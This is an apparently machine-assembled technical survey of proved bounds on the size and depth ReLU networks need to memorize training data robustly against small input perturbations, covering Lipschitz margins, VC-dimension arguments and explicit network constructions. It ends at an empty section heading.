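# Adversarial robustness of ReLU networks: what is proved about the size and depth it needs

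## ReLU networks, their size, and the measures of robustness

A classifier is adversarially robust if its answer stays the same when somebody changes its input slightly. Neural networks often lack this property. Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that changing an image too slightly for a person to notice can make a trained network misclassify it, and researchers have been designing attacks and defences ever since. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) reports that on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the best defence at the time had an accuracy below 50% under very small changes, while ordinary networks exceeded 95% on unchanged images.

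Besides the experiments, there are theorems about what a network needs to resist such changes. Most of them concern ReLU networks, and most are about how many neurons, layers and parameters a robust network must have, and whether that is more than a network needs just to fit its training data.

### The network and its size

The input x of a ReLU network is a list of d numbers, such as the brightness of d pixels. Each hidden layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), σ(z) = max(0, z), to every entry of the result. The ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The first hidden layer computes h₁ = σ(W₁x + b₁), the second computes h₂ = σ(W₂h₁ + b₂), and so on. The last layer omits the ReLU and produces a single number f(x). With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the sign of f(x) is the predicted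 class.

Depth is the number of layers of weights, and width, written k, is the largest number of neurons in any hidden layer. A depth-2 network therefore has one hidden layer, and its formula fits on a line:

f(x) = v₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + vₖσ(wₖ·x + bₖ) + c

Each neuron is zero on one side of a flat boundary and rises linearly on the other, so f is continuous and consists of flat pieces joined at creases. Some papers leave out the constant c. This changes little, because one extra neuron with zero weights and a positive bias can supply the constant.

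The parameter count P covers all weights and biases. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) includes those equal to zero, so a layer with a inputs and b neurons has (a + 1)b parameters, and a depth-2 network with d inputs, k hidden neurons and one output has P = k(d + 2) + 1. For 500 hidden neurons and the 784 pixels of an MNIST image (a handwritten digit), P is 393,001. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) counts only the non-zero weights, which can give a much smaller number for a sparse network. The theorems give sizes only up to constant factors. O(N) means at most a constant times N, Ω(N) means at least a constant times N, and a tilde, as in Õ(N), means that logarithmic factors are also dropped.

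### Radius, separation and their ratio

An adversarial perturbation of an input x is a vector z such that the network classifies x + z differently from x. Its length is Euclidean unless stated otherwise. The robustness radius r is the distance within which no change to the input changes its classification. A network memorizes N training examples if it fits every label exactly, and it memorizes them robustly if it gives the correct label throughout the ball of radius r around each example.

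Researchers use "gives the correct label" in two senses. Kim and colleagues require the output to equal the label throughout the ball, as do Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025) in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization*. Li and colleagues require only that the output have the correct sign, as do Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*. The difference affects how steep a robust network has to be.

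The data set a ceiling on r. Let δ, the separation, be the smallest distance between two training examples with different labels, and take a pair at exactly that distance. Their midpoint lies δ/2 from both. If r were δ/2, the midpoint would belong to both balls and would need both labels. Leaving the edges out of the balls does not rescue the case r = δ/2 for a continuous function, as Kim and colleagues point out. A continuous f that equals +1 everywhere inside one ball must also equal +1 at its edge, hence at the midpoint, and the other ball forces −1 at the same place. (There is a loophole if only signs count and the edges are left out. On the line, f(x) = x gives the right sign at every distance below 1 from examples at −1 and +1.)

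The robustness ratio ρ = 2r/δ expresses the radius as a fraction of its upper limit, δ/2, so it lies between 0 and 1. The network size needed depends on r and δ only through this ratio. If f robustly memorizes a dataset with radius r, then x ↦ f(x/c) robustly memorizes the same dataset scaled by a factor c, with radius cr. Building this new network only requires dividing the first layer's weights by c, so the number of parameters stays the same.

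In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the separation of four image datasets in the ℓ∞ norm, where the length of a change is the largest change to any single coordinate. On CIFAR-10, the closest training images of different classes were 0.212 apart (pixel values run from 0 to 1), and the usual attack radius in experiments is 0.031, so ρ is about 0.29. On MNIST, ρ is 0.27. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, it is 0.66 after three duplicate or noisy examples are removed. The datasets are therefore separated widely enough to permit the attack radii used in standard experiments.

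These ratios do not carry over to Euclidean distance. An ℓ∞ ball of radius r is a cube whose corners lie r√d from its centre. Egosi and colleagues measure separation in the Euclidean norm even when perturbations are in ℓ∞, so they need r below δ/(2√d) to guarantee robustness at radius r for every dataset with separation δ.

### The Lipschitz constant and what it guarantees

The Lipschitz constant Lip(f) is the largest ratio |f(x) − f(x′)| / ‖x − x′‖ over all pairs of distinct inputs, or the steepest slope of f anywhere. It describes the network over its whole input space, whereas the radius describes it near particular inputs.

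A small Lipschitz constant guarantees robustness. Suppose that x has label +1, that Lip(f) = L, and that f(x) = m > 0, where m is the margin. Moving the input a distance t changes the output by at most Lt, so the output is at least m − Lt. This is positive when t < m/L, so no change shorter than m/L can alter the predicted label. The same argument with the signs reversed covers the label −1.

With several classes, the network has one output per class, and the margin m is the correct class's output minus the largest of the others. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved that the guaranteed radius is m/(√2·L). The √2 appears because the difference between two outputs can change by up to √2 times the distance the output vector moves. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, derives its guarantee from the same margin.

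For two classes, the bound can deliver the largest radius that the data allow. Consider the function

f(x) = (distance from x to the nearest negative example − distance from x to the nearest positive example) / δ

which Yang and colleagues use in a slightly different notation. Each distance changes by at most t when x moves by t, so Lip(f) is at most 2/δ. At a positive example the first distance is at least δ and the second is zero, so the margin is at least 1. The guaranteed radius is δ/2, and every ρ below 1 is within reach. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, prove much the same with another function. Neither function is a ReLU network in general, because Euclidean distance is curved and a ReLU network is made of flat pieces.

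The guarantee runs in one direction only. Take d = 1, with an example labelled −1 at x = −1 and an example labelled +1 at x = 1, so that δ = 2. For any s ≥ 1, the depth-2 network

f(x) = σ(sx + 1) − σ(sx − 1) − 1

equals −1 to the left of −1/s, climbs with slope s, and equals +1 to the right of 1/s. Its Lipschitz constant is s and its margin at both examples is 1, so with s = 100 the bound promises a radius of 0.01. The actual radius is nearly a hundred times larger. The output is exactly +1 for every change of up to 0.99 to the positive example, so ρ = 0.99. The network is flat around the data and steep in between, where there are no data.

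Under the exact-label reading, robustness forces this steepness. The two balls around the closest pair of opposite examples are δ − 2r apart, and the output must change from −1 to +1 across that gap. So Lip(f) is at least 2/(δ − 2r) = 2/(δ(1 − ρ)), which grows without limit as ρ approaches 1.

This matters for interpreting the law of robustness, a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of any network of a given size that fits noisy labels. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020) conjectured the law in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, and Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved it for a broad class of models in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. A large Lipschitz constant means that f is steep somewhere, but it does not imply that any training example is close to an input that f gets wrong.

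A local Lipschitz constant, which considers the slope only inside a ball around x, gives a better bound, and the proof above still holds if m/L is at most the ball's radius. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated how much each step weakens the bound in one ordinarily trained network. Most of the loss, a factor of 39.9, came from using a computed upper bound on the Lipschitz constant instead of its true value. Replacing the global constant with the local one improved the bound by a factor of only 1.13, and the smallest perturbation an attack could find was a further 1.82 times larger. These figures are estimates because Tsuzuku and colleagues used the steepest gradient they could find as the slope. Still, the figures suggest that the gap, which can be arbitrarily large in the one-dimensional example, was modest in that network.

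### Training examples and fresh inputs

Li and colleagues define the robust training error as the share of training examples for which some change of at most r makes the network give a wrong answer. A network robustly memorizes its N training examples when this error is zero. The robust test error is the probability that such a change exists for a fresh input drawn from the same distribution as the training data. When r = 0, these are the ordinary training and test errors.

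Zero robust training error can leave the test error unconstrained. If the inputs are drawn uniformly from the unit sphere in high dimension d, Bubeck and Sellke note that all pairs are at least 1 apart with overwhelming probability, so long as the number of examples N grows no faster than a power of d. The same holds for the distance from a new input to every training example. The network is correct on balls of radius below 1/2 around the training examples, but the new input is more than 1/2 away from all of these balls. Real images are less scattered, but they also show a gap between training and test error. In 2022, Li and colleagues cited robust training accuracy of nearly 100% on CIFAR-10, while every existing method still had a large robust test error.

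Bubeck and Sellke regard the relationship between training error, Lipschitz constant and robust test error as an open problem. In their discussion of real data, they assume that a network with a small robust test error should also have a small Lipschitz constant. This does not always hold. If all the data lie at −1 and +1, the steep network above has a robust test error of zero at r = 0.99 but a Lipschitz constant of 100.

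### Counting labellings: the VC dimension

Several lower bounds on network size use the VC dimension, which is the number of points in the largest set that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. For example, a network with one real input and one hidden neuron computes f(x) = vσ(wx + b) + c. This function is monotone, so its sign changes at most once. Networks of this form can give two points any of the four possible labellings, but they cannot give three points the labels +, −, + in order, so their VC dimension is 2. Networks with two hidden neurons can give the points −1, 0 and 1 all eight labellings, including +, −, +, which σ(x) + σ(−x) − 1/2 produces.

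Goldberg and Jerrum proved in 1995 that ReLU networks with P parameters have a VC dimension of at most order P². Networks that can fit every labelling of N points must therefore have at least order √N parameters. About that many are also enough for plain memorization, as shown by deep, narrow constructions such as those of Yang and Yang (2026) in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*.

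### Existence, size and training

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) listed four possible explanations for why trained networks are not robust: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, the data suffice but the computation is intractable, or no one has found the right algorithm yet. The distance function above rules out the first explanation for separated training data. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) adds a fifth explanation, based on network size, that robust classifiers may exist but have to be more complex than ordinary ones, in some examples exponentially more.

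The theorems answer three separate questions: whether a robust network exists for the data, how large it must be, and whether training finds it.

An upper bound on size means that for every dataset with a given N, d and ρ, some network of the stated size memorizes the dataset robustly. The proof usually constructs this network. A lower bound means that for at least one such dataset, no smaller network can do this. Because a lower bound concerns the worst case, a much smaller network may be enough for a particular dataset.

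Neither form covers training. Huster and colleagues warn that the existence of their function does not indicate how easy it is to learn one that also works on new examples, and they expect their own to do badly on them. Vardi and colleagues prove that for certain datasets, gradient flow (gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps), once it fits the data, converges to a non-robust depth-2 network even though a robust network of the same depth exists.

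### Converting between the papers

The papers use different symbols and scale their inputs differently. A perturbation of length 1 on the sphere of radius √d corresponds to one of length 1/√d on the unit sphere. Rescaling a network's inputs from the larger sphere to the unit sphere multiplies its Lipschitz constant by √d. The ratio ρ is the same on both spheres.

Notation also differs between papers. Li and colleagues write δ for the radius and 2ε for the separation, while this report writes r for the radius and δ for the separation. Their condition "δ below ε/2" therefore means r < δ/4 here, or ρ < 1/2.

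| Work | Inputs | Its separation (δ here) | Its radius (r here) | Other symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egosi and colleagues | any scale | δ | σ | |
| Kim and colleagues | any scale | 2ε | μ | ρ = μ/ε |
| Li and colleagues | unit ball or unit cube | 2ε | δ | |
| Yang and colleagues | any scale | 2r | ε | |
| Yang and Yang | unit ball | δ, over all pairs whatever their labels | none | W for k |
| Vardi and colleagues | sphere of radius √d | at least √(2(1 − c)d) if inner products are at most cd | R(d), up to constants | m for N |
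| Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj | unit sphere | at least 1 with high probability | uses Lip(f) | n for N |
| Bubeck and Sellke | unit scale | at least 1 with high probability on the unit sphere | uses Lip(f) | n for N, p for P |

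## A two-layer network with one neuron per training example

Separated data always have a robust classifier, but the distance function used to prove this is not a ReLU network. The simplest ReLU network with a provable radius has depth 2 and one neuron per training example. Vardi and colleagues contrast this robust network with the one gradient flow finds.

### The construction and its proof

Let the inputs x₁, …, x_N have norm √d, let their labels be +1 or −1, and suppose that xᵢ·xⱼ is at most cd for every pair, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. Since xᵢ·xᵢ = d, this says that the cosine of the angle between any two inputs is at most c. The theorem states that some depth-2 network of width N then outputs exactly yᵢ at every xᵢ, and that no change of length (1 − c)√d/4 or less flips the sign of its output there. The network is

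f(x) = y₁σ(w₁·x + b) + … + y_Nσ(w_N·x + b)

with wⱼ = 2xⱼ/(d(1 − c)) and b = −(1 + c)/(1 − c).

The weights of neuron j point towards example j. Its negative bias keeps it inactive until xⱼ·x exceeds d(1 + c)/2, which is halfway between d, the value of xⱼ·x at example j, and cd, the largest value it can take at any other example.

To check the labels, write zⱼ(x) = wⱼ·x + b for the number that enters the ReLU of neuron j. At example i,

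zᵢ(xᵢ) = 2/(1 − c) − (1 + c)/(1 − c) = 1

and for every other neuron j,

zⱼ(xᵢ) ≤ 2c/(1 − c) − (1 + c)/(1 − c) = −1.

The ReLU turns the negative values into zeros. Only neuron i contributes, and f(xᵢ) = yᵢ.

If the input moves a distance t from xᵢ, each zⱼ changes by at most 2t/((1 − c)√d), because every weight vector has length 2/((1 − c)√d). For t = (1 − c)√d/4, this bound is 1/2, so zᵢ is still at least 1/2 and every other zⱼ is still at most −1/2. Neuron i therefore remains the only active one, and the output has the sign of yᵢ. Since neither bound reaches 0, flipping the sign requires a change strictly longer than t. Adding neurons with zero weights extends the construction to any width above N.

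Two inputs whose inner product is exactly cd are √(2(1 − c)d) apart. If the closest pair with opposite labels has this inner product, the theorem guarantees a robustness ratio ρ of √(1 − c)/(2√2), or about 0.35√(1 − c). This ratio does not depend on N or d, so as long as c stays fixed, adding examples makes the network wider but does not reduce the guaranteed share of the largest conceivable radius.

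Inside the ball, this network's output ranges from 1/2 to 3/2 times the label, so the network is robust only in that the output's sign is correct. A network of twice the width outputs the exact label yᵢ on the whole ball of radius (1 − c)√d/4. It replaces each σ(zⱼ) with σ(zⱼ + 1/2) − σ(zⱼ − 1/2), which is 0 when zⱼ ≤ −1/2 and 1 when zⱼ ≥ 1/2.

### Why random inputs satisfy the condition

For inputs scaled to the unit sphere, the condition with c = 1/2 requires every two inputs to be at least 1 apart. Random inputs almost always meet this when N grows no faster than a power of d. Vardi and colleagues prove it as follows.

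Take two random points on the unit sphere and rotate the sphere so that one of them becomes (1, 0, …, 0). Their inner product is now the first coordinate of the other point. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has size about 1/√d. The probability density of its absolute value at y is at most d(1 − y²)^((d−3)/2), and for y ≥ 1/2 this is at most d(3/4)^((d−3)/2). There are fewer than N² pairs, so the probability that any pair has an inner product above 1/2 in absolute value is at most

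N² · d · (3/4)^((d−3)/2).

If N is at most a power of d, the first two factors grow polynomially while the last shrinks exponentially. With d = 10,000 and 100 million inputs, the bound is below 10⁻⁶⁰⁰. Scaling the sphere to radius √d multiplies the inner products by d, so the limit of 1/2 becomes d/2.

For large d the correlations are much weaker than this. The same lemma shows that all the cosines are at most log(d)/√d with probability tending to 1. So c can shrink towards 0, and the guaranteed radius then approaches √d/4.

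### An example with 3,000 inputs

Let d = 10,000 and take N = 3,000 orthogonal inputs of norm 100, where xᵢ has the entry 100 in coordinate i and zeros elsewhere. Half the labels are +1 and half are −1. The proof works with c = 0. Neuron j has weight 0.02 on coordinate j, zero weight on the others, and bias −1, so it is active when coordinate j exceeds 50.

The theorem guarantees a radius of √d/4 = 25. The inputs are 100√2 ≈ 141.4 apart, so the ceiling is 70.7 and the guaranteed ρ is about 0.35.

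Much of the gap comes from the proof, which covers changes only up to length 25 because it keeps the active neuron's output at 1/2 or more, a stronger condition than the correct sign requires. For every change shorter than 50, neuron i stays active and all the others stay inactive, as Vardi and colleagues note in a similar example. The true radius is therefore 50, and ρ is 0.71.

A perturbation of size 50 can reduce the output to 0, because lowering coordinate i from 100 to 50 switches off neuron i and no other neuron is active. For the output to take the wrong sign, coordinate i has to fall and a coordinate belonging to an example of the other class has to rise. The smallest such perturbation changes each by 50 and reaches the midpoint between the two examples, 70.7 from the original. Perturbations of size between 50 and 70.7 can therefore remove the correct sign but cannot produce the wrong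 one.

The bias is essential. If we set it to 0 and halve the weights, the network still fits every label, but each example now lies on the boundary where the other 2,999 neurons become active. Raising the 1,500 coordinates of the opposite class by 0.067 each and lowering the example's own coordinate i by the same amount, a change of total length only 2.6, brings the output to 0.

### What fewer neurons can do

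Two neurons are enough to fit the same labels without robustness. Because the inputs are linearly independent, some vector w satisfies w·xᵢ = yᵢ for every i. The two neurons compute σ(w·x) and σ(−w·x), and their difference is w·x. This network has 20,005 weights and biases, while the one with 3,000 neurons has about 30 million.

The smaller network is far less robust. Here w is the sum of all yᵢxᵢ/d. Its length is √(N/d) ≈ 0.55, so every example lies only 1.83 from the boundary w·x = 0. No other linear classifier keeps all the examples farther from its boundary. If every example is on the correct side of a flat boundary and at least r from it, the same is true of the averages of the two classes, so these averages are at least 2r apart. They are only 3.65 apart, so r is at most about 1.83.

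When N exceeds d, plain fitting still needs only about one neuron for every d examples if the inputs are in general position. Eric Baum found a construction of this size in 1988, and *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks* (2020) extends it to ReLU networks. Baum's construction encloses up to d examples of one class in a slab around a hyperplane. The slab has to be thin enough to exclude all other examples, so the radius of robustness can be very small.

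There are also networks between these extremes. Bubeck and colleagues, in the paper that conjectured the law of robustness, let one neuron serve a group of m examples with the same label. In the 3,000-point example, take w to be the sum of the group's inputs divided by d, and use the neuron σ(w·x − 1/2) with output weight 2 or −2. The value of w·x is 1 at the group's own examples and 0 at all others. The length of w is √m/100, so the radius is 50/√m:

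| Examples per neuron | Neurons | Radius | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 50 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 750 | 25 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 30 | 5 | 0.07 |

A quarter of the neurons is thus enough to reach the radius that the theorem guarantees with 3,000. In general, this method needs 2ρ²N neurons on orthogonal data, up to rounding. For random inputs on the unit sphere, Bubeck and colleagues prove that grouping gives a network of width k a Lipschitz constant of order N log(d)/k, for k between about N log(N)/d and N.

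### A smooth version

A radius at the training examples leaves open how quickly the output changes elsewhere. Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, constructs a network of width 2N whose Lipschitz constant on the unit sphere is below 5. The inputs lie on that sphere, their pairwise inner products are at most 1/8 in absolute value, and the labels can be any numbers between −1 and 1. The network is

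f(x) = y₁h(x₁·x) + … + y_Nh(x_N·x), with h(u) = 4σ(u − 3/4) − 4σ(u − 1).

The function h is a ramp that is 0 up to u = 3/4, rises with slope 4, and stays at 1 from u = 1. At xᵢ, the ramp of example i is 1 and all the others are 0, so f(xᵢ) = yᵢ.

The threshold of 3/4 ensures that no two ramps rise at the same point of the sphere. If x had an inner product above 3/4 with both xᵢ and xⱼ, its inner product with xᵢ + xⱼ would exceed 3/2, and so would the length of xᵢ + xⱼ. But that length is at most 3/2, because its square is 2 + 2xᵢ·xⱼ, which is at most 9/4.

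It remains to bound the slope of a single ramp. Along a path on the sphere, xᵢ·x changes by at most √(1 − (xᵢ·x)²) per unit of distance travelled. This is at most √7/4 where the ramp is rising, so the output changes by at most √7 ≈ 2.65 per unit. The straight-line distance between two points can be shorter than the path along the sphere by a factor of up to π/2, which gives

Lip(f) ≤ (π/2)√7 ≈ 4.16 on the sphere.

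Random inputs meet the 1/8 condition with probability at least 1 − 1/N once d is at least a constant times log N. Shmalo checked the construction numerically for sizes from 100 examples in 200 dimensions to 800 examples in 1,600 dimensions. The largest slope along the sphere in the samples was 2.65 each time. The construction nearly matches the lower bound for depth-2 networks of this width that fit random labels.

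Half of the 2N neurons always output 0 on the sphere, because xᵢ·x never exceeds 1 there and so σ(xᵢ·x − 1) = 0. Bubeck and colleagues had already given a version with N neurons in 2020, the sum of the terms 10yᵢσ(xᵢ·x − 0.9), and bounded its Lipschitz constant on the sphere by 10.

For a training example labelled +1 or −1, the Lipschitz bound guarantees the correct sign at all points of the sphere less than 1/4.16 ≈ 0.24 away. This does not enlarge the radius at the data, because the ramp itself keeps the correct sign up to a distance of 0.71, where xᵢ·x falls to 3/4. But the bound also applies away from the training examples. If the output at a point on the sphere is m, it keeps its sign at all points of the sphere closer than |m|/4.16. The size of the output also changes gradually, unlike that of the one-dimensional network with slope 100 in the previous section.

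The bound does not extend to inputs off the sphere. If the training inputs are orthogonal, all N ramps rise at once at a point whose inner product with each input is 0.9. The network's slope there is 4√N, or about 219 for 3,000 examples. This point is far from the sphere, at distance 0.9√N from the origin, but it is still in the network's input space.

### Limits of the construction

The guarantee weakens quickly as inputs become more correlated. Each neuron separates its example from the rest with a flat boundary, which cuts a cap off the sphere. A small cap is much shallower than it is wide, so a short move towards the centre of the sphere crosses the boundary. If the two closest inputs are a distance s apart, the boundary can be at most s²/(4√d) from its example, while the ceiling for a pair with opposite labels is s/2. With c = 0.99, the theorem guarantees only 3.5% of the ceiling. Two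 nearly identical inputs with the same label weaken the guarantee in the same way, even though they do not reduce the separation δ.

The network usually fails to classify new inputs. In the 3,000-point example, a new input of norm 100 that is orthogonal to the training inputs activates no neuron, so the output is exactly 0. The same happens with overwhelming probability for a random input from the sphere, since its inner product with a training input is typically about 100 and a neuron activates only when that product exceeds 5,000.

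Both difficulties can disappear when the data form clusters. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) studies inputs scattered around a limited number of nearly orthogonal centres of norm √d, with one label per cluster. It proves that some depth-2 network classifies fresh inputs from these clusters correctly and that, with high probability, only a change of order √d flips its answer. *Feature Averaging* (2024) gives a similar network with a robust radius of √d/3. This network has one neuron σ(μ·x − d/2) for each cluster centre μ, so its width depends on the number of clusters, not on N. If the centres are orthogonal, each μ·x is d/2 from the threshold when x is a centre. A change of length √d/3 shifts μ·x by at most d/3, which leaves d/6 for the scatter within the cluster.

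The construction also gives only an upper bound on the width and does not prove that N neurons are necessary. The network with 750 neurons shows that a smaller width can achieve the guaranteed radius on some datasets, even at depth 2. With more layers, the width can be much smaller still. Egosi and colleagues first map the data linearly into fewer dimensions and then compute the distances to the training examples step by step in successive layers, which replaces much of the width used here with depth.

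## How many parameters robust fitting costs

The depth-2 network with one neuron per training example has about Nd parameters, and its proof covers only well-spread inputs on a sphere. Deeper networks can store labels with far fewer parameters. The number of extra parameters robustness requires comes from comparing the smallest networks that can do plain and robust memorization on worst-case datasets. Plain memorization needs about √N parameters. The number for robust memorization depends on the ratio ρ, and Kim and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on it over the whole range of ρ from 0 to 1.

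### Plain memorization with about √N parameters

In 2021, Gal Vardi, Gilad Yehudai and Ohad Shamir constructed networks whose parameter count is within logarithmic factors of the √N lower bound given by the VC dimension. The networks have width 12 and depth of order √N.

The first layer maps every input to a single number, scaled so that the numbers of any two examples differ by at least 2. The whole-number part identifies the example. The construction sorts the examples by this number and splits them into √N blocks of √N examples. Each block gets two long integers, one that joins the binary digits of its inputs and one that does the same for its labels. The network uses a few neurons per block to find the one an input belongs to, then loads that block's two integers. It compares the input with each entry in the first integer and outputs the label at the matching position in the second. The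 same layers do this for every block, because only the loaded integers differ. The network therefore needs about √N parameters to find the block plus √N to read it, instead of N.

The network extracts the digits by repeatedly applying the triangle function φ(z) = σ(σ(2z) − σ(4z − 2)), which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the unit interval and falls back to 0 on the second. Each application moves the next binary digit to the front, where a few neurons can read it.

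Yang and Yang generalize this design by reading several entries at once, which makes the network wider and shallower. For a fixed input dimension, their networks of width k and depth L satisfy

k²L² log k = O(N(log(1/δ) + log C)),

where C is the number of classes and δ, in this formula only, is the smallest distance between any two inputs, whatever their labels. Apart from logarithms, the product of width and depth stays near √N, so ten times the width allows a tenth of the depth. But L layers of width k have about k²L parameters, or k√N when kL is √N. Ten times the width therefore also means ten times the parameters, and narrow networks are the cheapest.

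The logarithm of 1/δ matters when examples lie extremely close together, because the network then needs more digits to tell them apart. Eduardo Sontag proved in 1997 that a network able to fit every set of N distinct points, however close, needs order N parameters. Yang and Yang also cite a 2026 result by Siegel that order N parameters are needed once 1/δ grows exponentially with N, even with only two labels. The √N figure holds when 1/δ grows no faster than a power of N.

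### Why robust networks must label more points

A class of networks that can robustly memorize any N examples has a VC dimension larger than N if ρ is large enough. Ruiqi Gao and colleagues (2019) and Li and colleagues (2022) used this to prove that robust memorization requires on the order of √(Nd) parameters. Kim and colleagues worked out how the argument depends on ρ.

In the plane, for example, suppose we want a network that labels the point (1, 0) + and the point (0, 1) −. We place a positive training example at (1, −1) and a negative one at (−1, 1). They are 2√2 apart, so the upper limit on the radius is √2, and a ratio of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 gives a radius of 1. Each of our two points is at distance 1 from the example with its label. A network that robustly memorizes the examples must therefore give both points the labels we wanted, by continuity, since they lie on the edges of the balls.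 To get two positive labels, we put the positive example at (1, 1) and the negative one at (−1, −1). The other two labellings work the same way.

In the plane this gains nothing, since two examples control two points. In more dimensions they control more. Take the unit vectors along the first j axes. Give the positive example the coordinate +1 on every axis whose unit vector should be positive and −1 on the other axes, and let the negative example be its mirror image. The examples are 2√j apart. Each unit vector differs from the example with its own label by 0 on its own axis and by 1 on the other j − 1, so it lies √(j − 1) away. The ball reaches it if ρ√j ≥ √(j − 1), which is the same as

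j ≤ 1/(1 − ρ²).

Two examples thus fix the labels of about 1/(1 − ρ²) points, though never more than d, because there are only d axes. With N examples, we can place N/2 such pairs far apart from one another, and the networks can label about N/(2(1 − ρ²)) points in every possible way. Since the VC dimension is at most of order P²,

P = Ω(√(N/(1 − ρ²))).

The bound reaches √(Nd) at ρ = √(1 − 1/d) and stays there for larger ρ. Most of the growth occurs when ρ is close to 1. The bound is 1.15 times √N at ρ = 0.5, 2.3 times at ρ = 0.9 and 7.1 times at ρ = 0.99. In 1,000 dimensions, it reaches the full factor of √d ≈ 32 at ρ ≈ 0.9995.

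Li and colleagues state their bound of √(Nd) without a condition on the radius, but it cannot hold for very small radii. When d = √N, the bound would require order N^(3/4) parameters, but the grid construction below uses only about √N at small ratios.

### A lower bound for every ratio

Kim and colleagues combine the VC bound with a bound on the width of the first hidden layer:

P = Ω((ρ²·min(N, d) + 1)·d + min(1/√(1 − ρ²), √d)·√N).

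The √N part is the VC term. The rest is the width term, which comes from datasets that require at least ρ²·min(N − 1, d) neurons in the first hidden layer, each with d weights and a bias.

When N exceeds d, the width term is about ρ²d², which is larger than the VC term for most realistic sizes. With d = 1,000 and ρ = 0.5, the width term is 250,000, and the VC term is larger only when N exceeds 47 billion examples.

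Plain memorization takes about √N + d parameters, where the d accounts for the first layer. Up to logarithmic factors, robust memorization provably needs more parameters once ρ²d² exceeds both √N and d. If N is much larger than d⁴, ρ²d² never exceeds √N, and the formula gives only a constant factor more parameters than plain memorization unless ρ is close to 1.

### Very small radii: numbering the cells of a grid

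Kim and colleagues show that for ρ up to 1/(5N√d), robust memorization needs no more parameters than plain memorization, apart from logarithmic factors. Their network maps each ball to a single whole number and then applies the construction for plain memorization.

The first layer projects the data onto m dimensions, with m of order log N. A random projection multiplies the distance between two points by about √(m/d), and some projection does roughly this for all pairs of examples at once. Examples that were δ apart end up at least (2/5)√(m/d)·δ apart. But a ball of radius r projects to a ball of the same radius, so the balls take up a larger share of the distance between examples, which is why √d appears in the limit on ρ.

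Next, the network scales the projected data until examples with different labels are at least √m apart, then divides the space into cubes of side 1. Two points in the same cube are less than √m apart, so no cube contains two examples with different labels.

The balls also have to stay clear of the cube walls, and a suitable shift of the grid achieves this. Along each axis, write down how far every example lies beyond the last wall. These are N numbers between 0 and 1. If we bend the unit interval into a loop, they leave a gap of at least 1/N somewhere, and a wall in the middle of that gap is at least 1/(2N) from every example. After the scaling, the balls have a radius of less than 1/(4N), so every ball fits inside one cube. (Rounding the shift to about log₂(6N) binary digits still leaves 1/(3N).)

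The network then numbers the cubes. If z₁, …, z_m are the coordinates of a point and the whole number R is at least as large as any of them, the number of its cube is

R^(m−1)·⌊z₁⌋ + R^(m−2)·⌊z₂⌋ + … + ⌊z_m⌋,

where ⌊z⌋ is z rounded down. The rounded coordinates act like the digits of a number in base R. Rounding down makes the value jump at every whole number, and a ReLU network cannot jump. But a network with five neurons per layer and about log R layers can round correctly everywhere except in a thin strip next to each whole number. No ball touches these strips, so all points of a ball get the same cube number. Examples with the same label may share a cube, which does no harm.

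The network must then memorize at most N whole numbers with their labels, which the 2021 construction does with about √N parameters. Including the projection, the network needs Õ(√N + d) parameters, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

The radii in this range are very small. For a million examples in 1,000 dimensions, ρ can be at most 6 × 10⁻⁹, so the radius is at most about three billionths of the separation.

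### The middle range and its errors

For ρ between 1/(5N√d) and 1/(5√d), each ball is still small enough for a cube, but there may be no shift of the grid that keeps all N balls away from the walls. Kim and colleagues therefore split the examples into groups of about g = 1/(5ρ√d) and shift the grid separately for each group. With only g examples to avoid, the widest gap along each axis is at least 1/g, which leaves room for larger balls. A group costs about √g parameters and there are N/g groups, so the total is

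(N/g)·√g = N/√g, which is of order N·d^(1/4)·ρ^(1/2).

Robust fitting takes √N parameters at the lower end of the range, where all N examples are in one group, and N parameters at the upper end, where each example is in its own group.

The network processes the groups one after another. Each subnetwork outputs the correct label, a positive whole number, on the balls of its group, and 0 in all cubes that contain none of the group's examples. The network keeps the largest output so far.

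Errors arise on balls outside the current group, because these can straddle a wall between cubes. The cube number should jump at the wall, but a ReLU network is continuous, so its output must pass through all the values in between, some of which may belong to cubes with a different label. Points in the strip beside the wall can then receive a wrong label, and if that label is larger than the correct one, it remains in the final output.

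Steeper weights make the strips thinner, which shrinks the mislabeled part of every ball. For any η above 0, steep enough weights give a random point in the ball the correct label with probability at least 1 − η. The middle result still falls short of robust memorization, because an attacker searches for a wrong point instead of drawing one at random, and even a very thin strip may contain one. If no errors are allowed, the best upper bound that Kim and colleagues report for this range is Õ(N + d), which they derive from Egosi and colleagues' networks of logarithmic width.

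These errors come from the rounding step. A continuous function can avoid them, since the distance function is continuous and separates the balls. If the network may also contain threshold neurons, whose output jumps, the same construction makes no errors and its parameter count is of the same order.

### Larger radii

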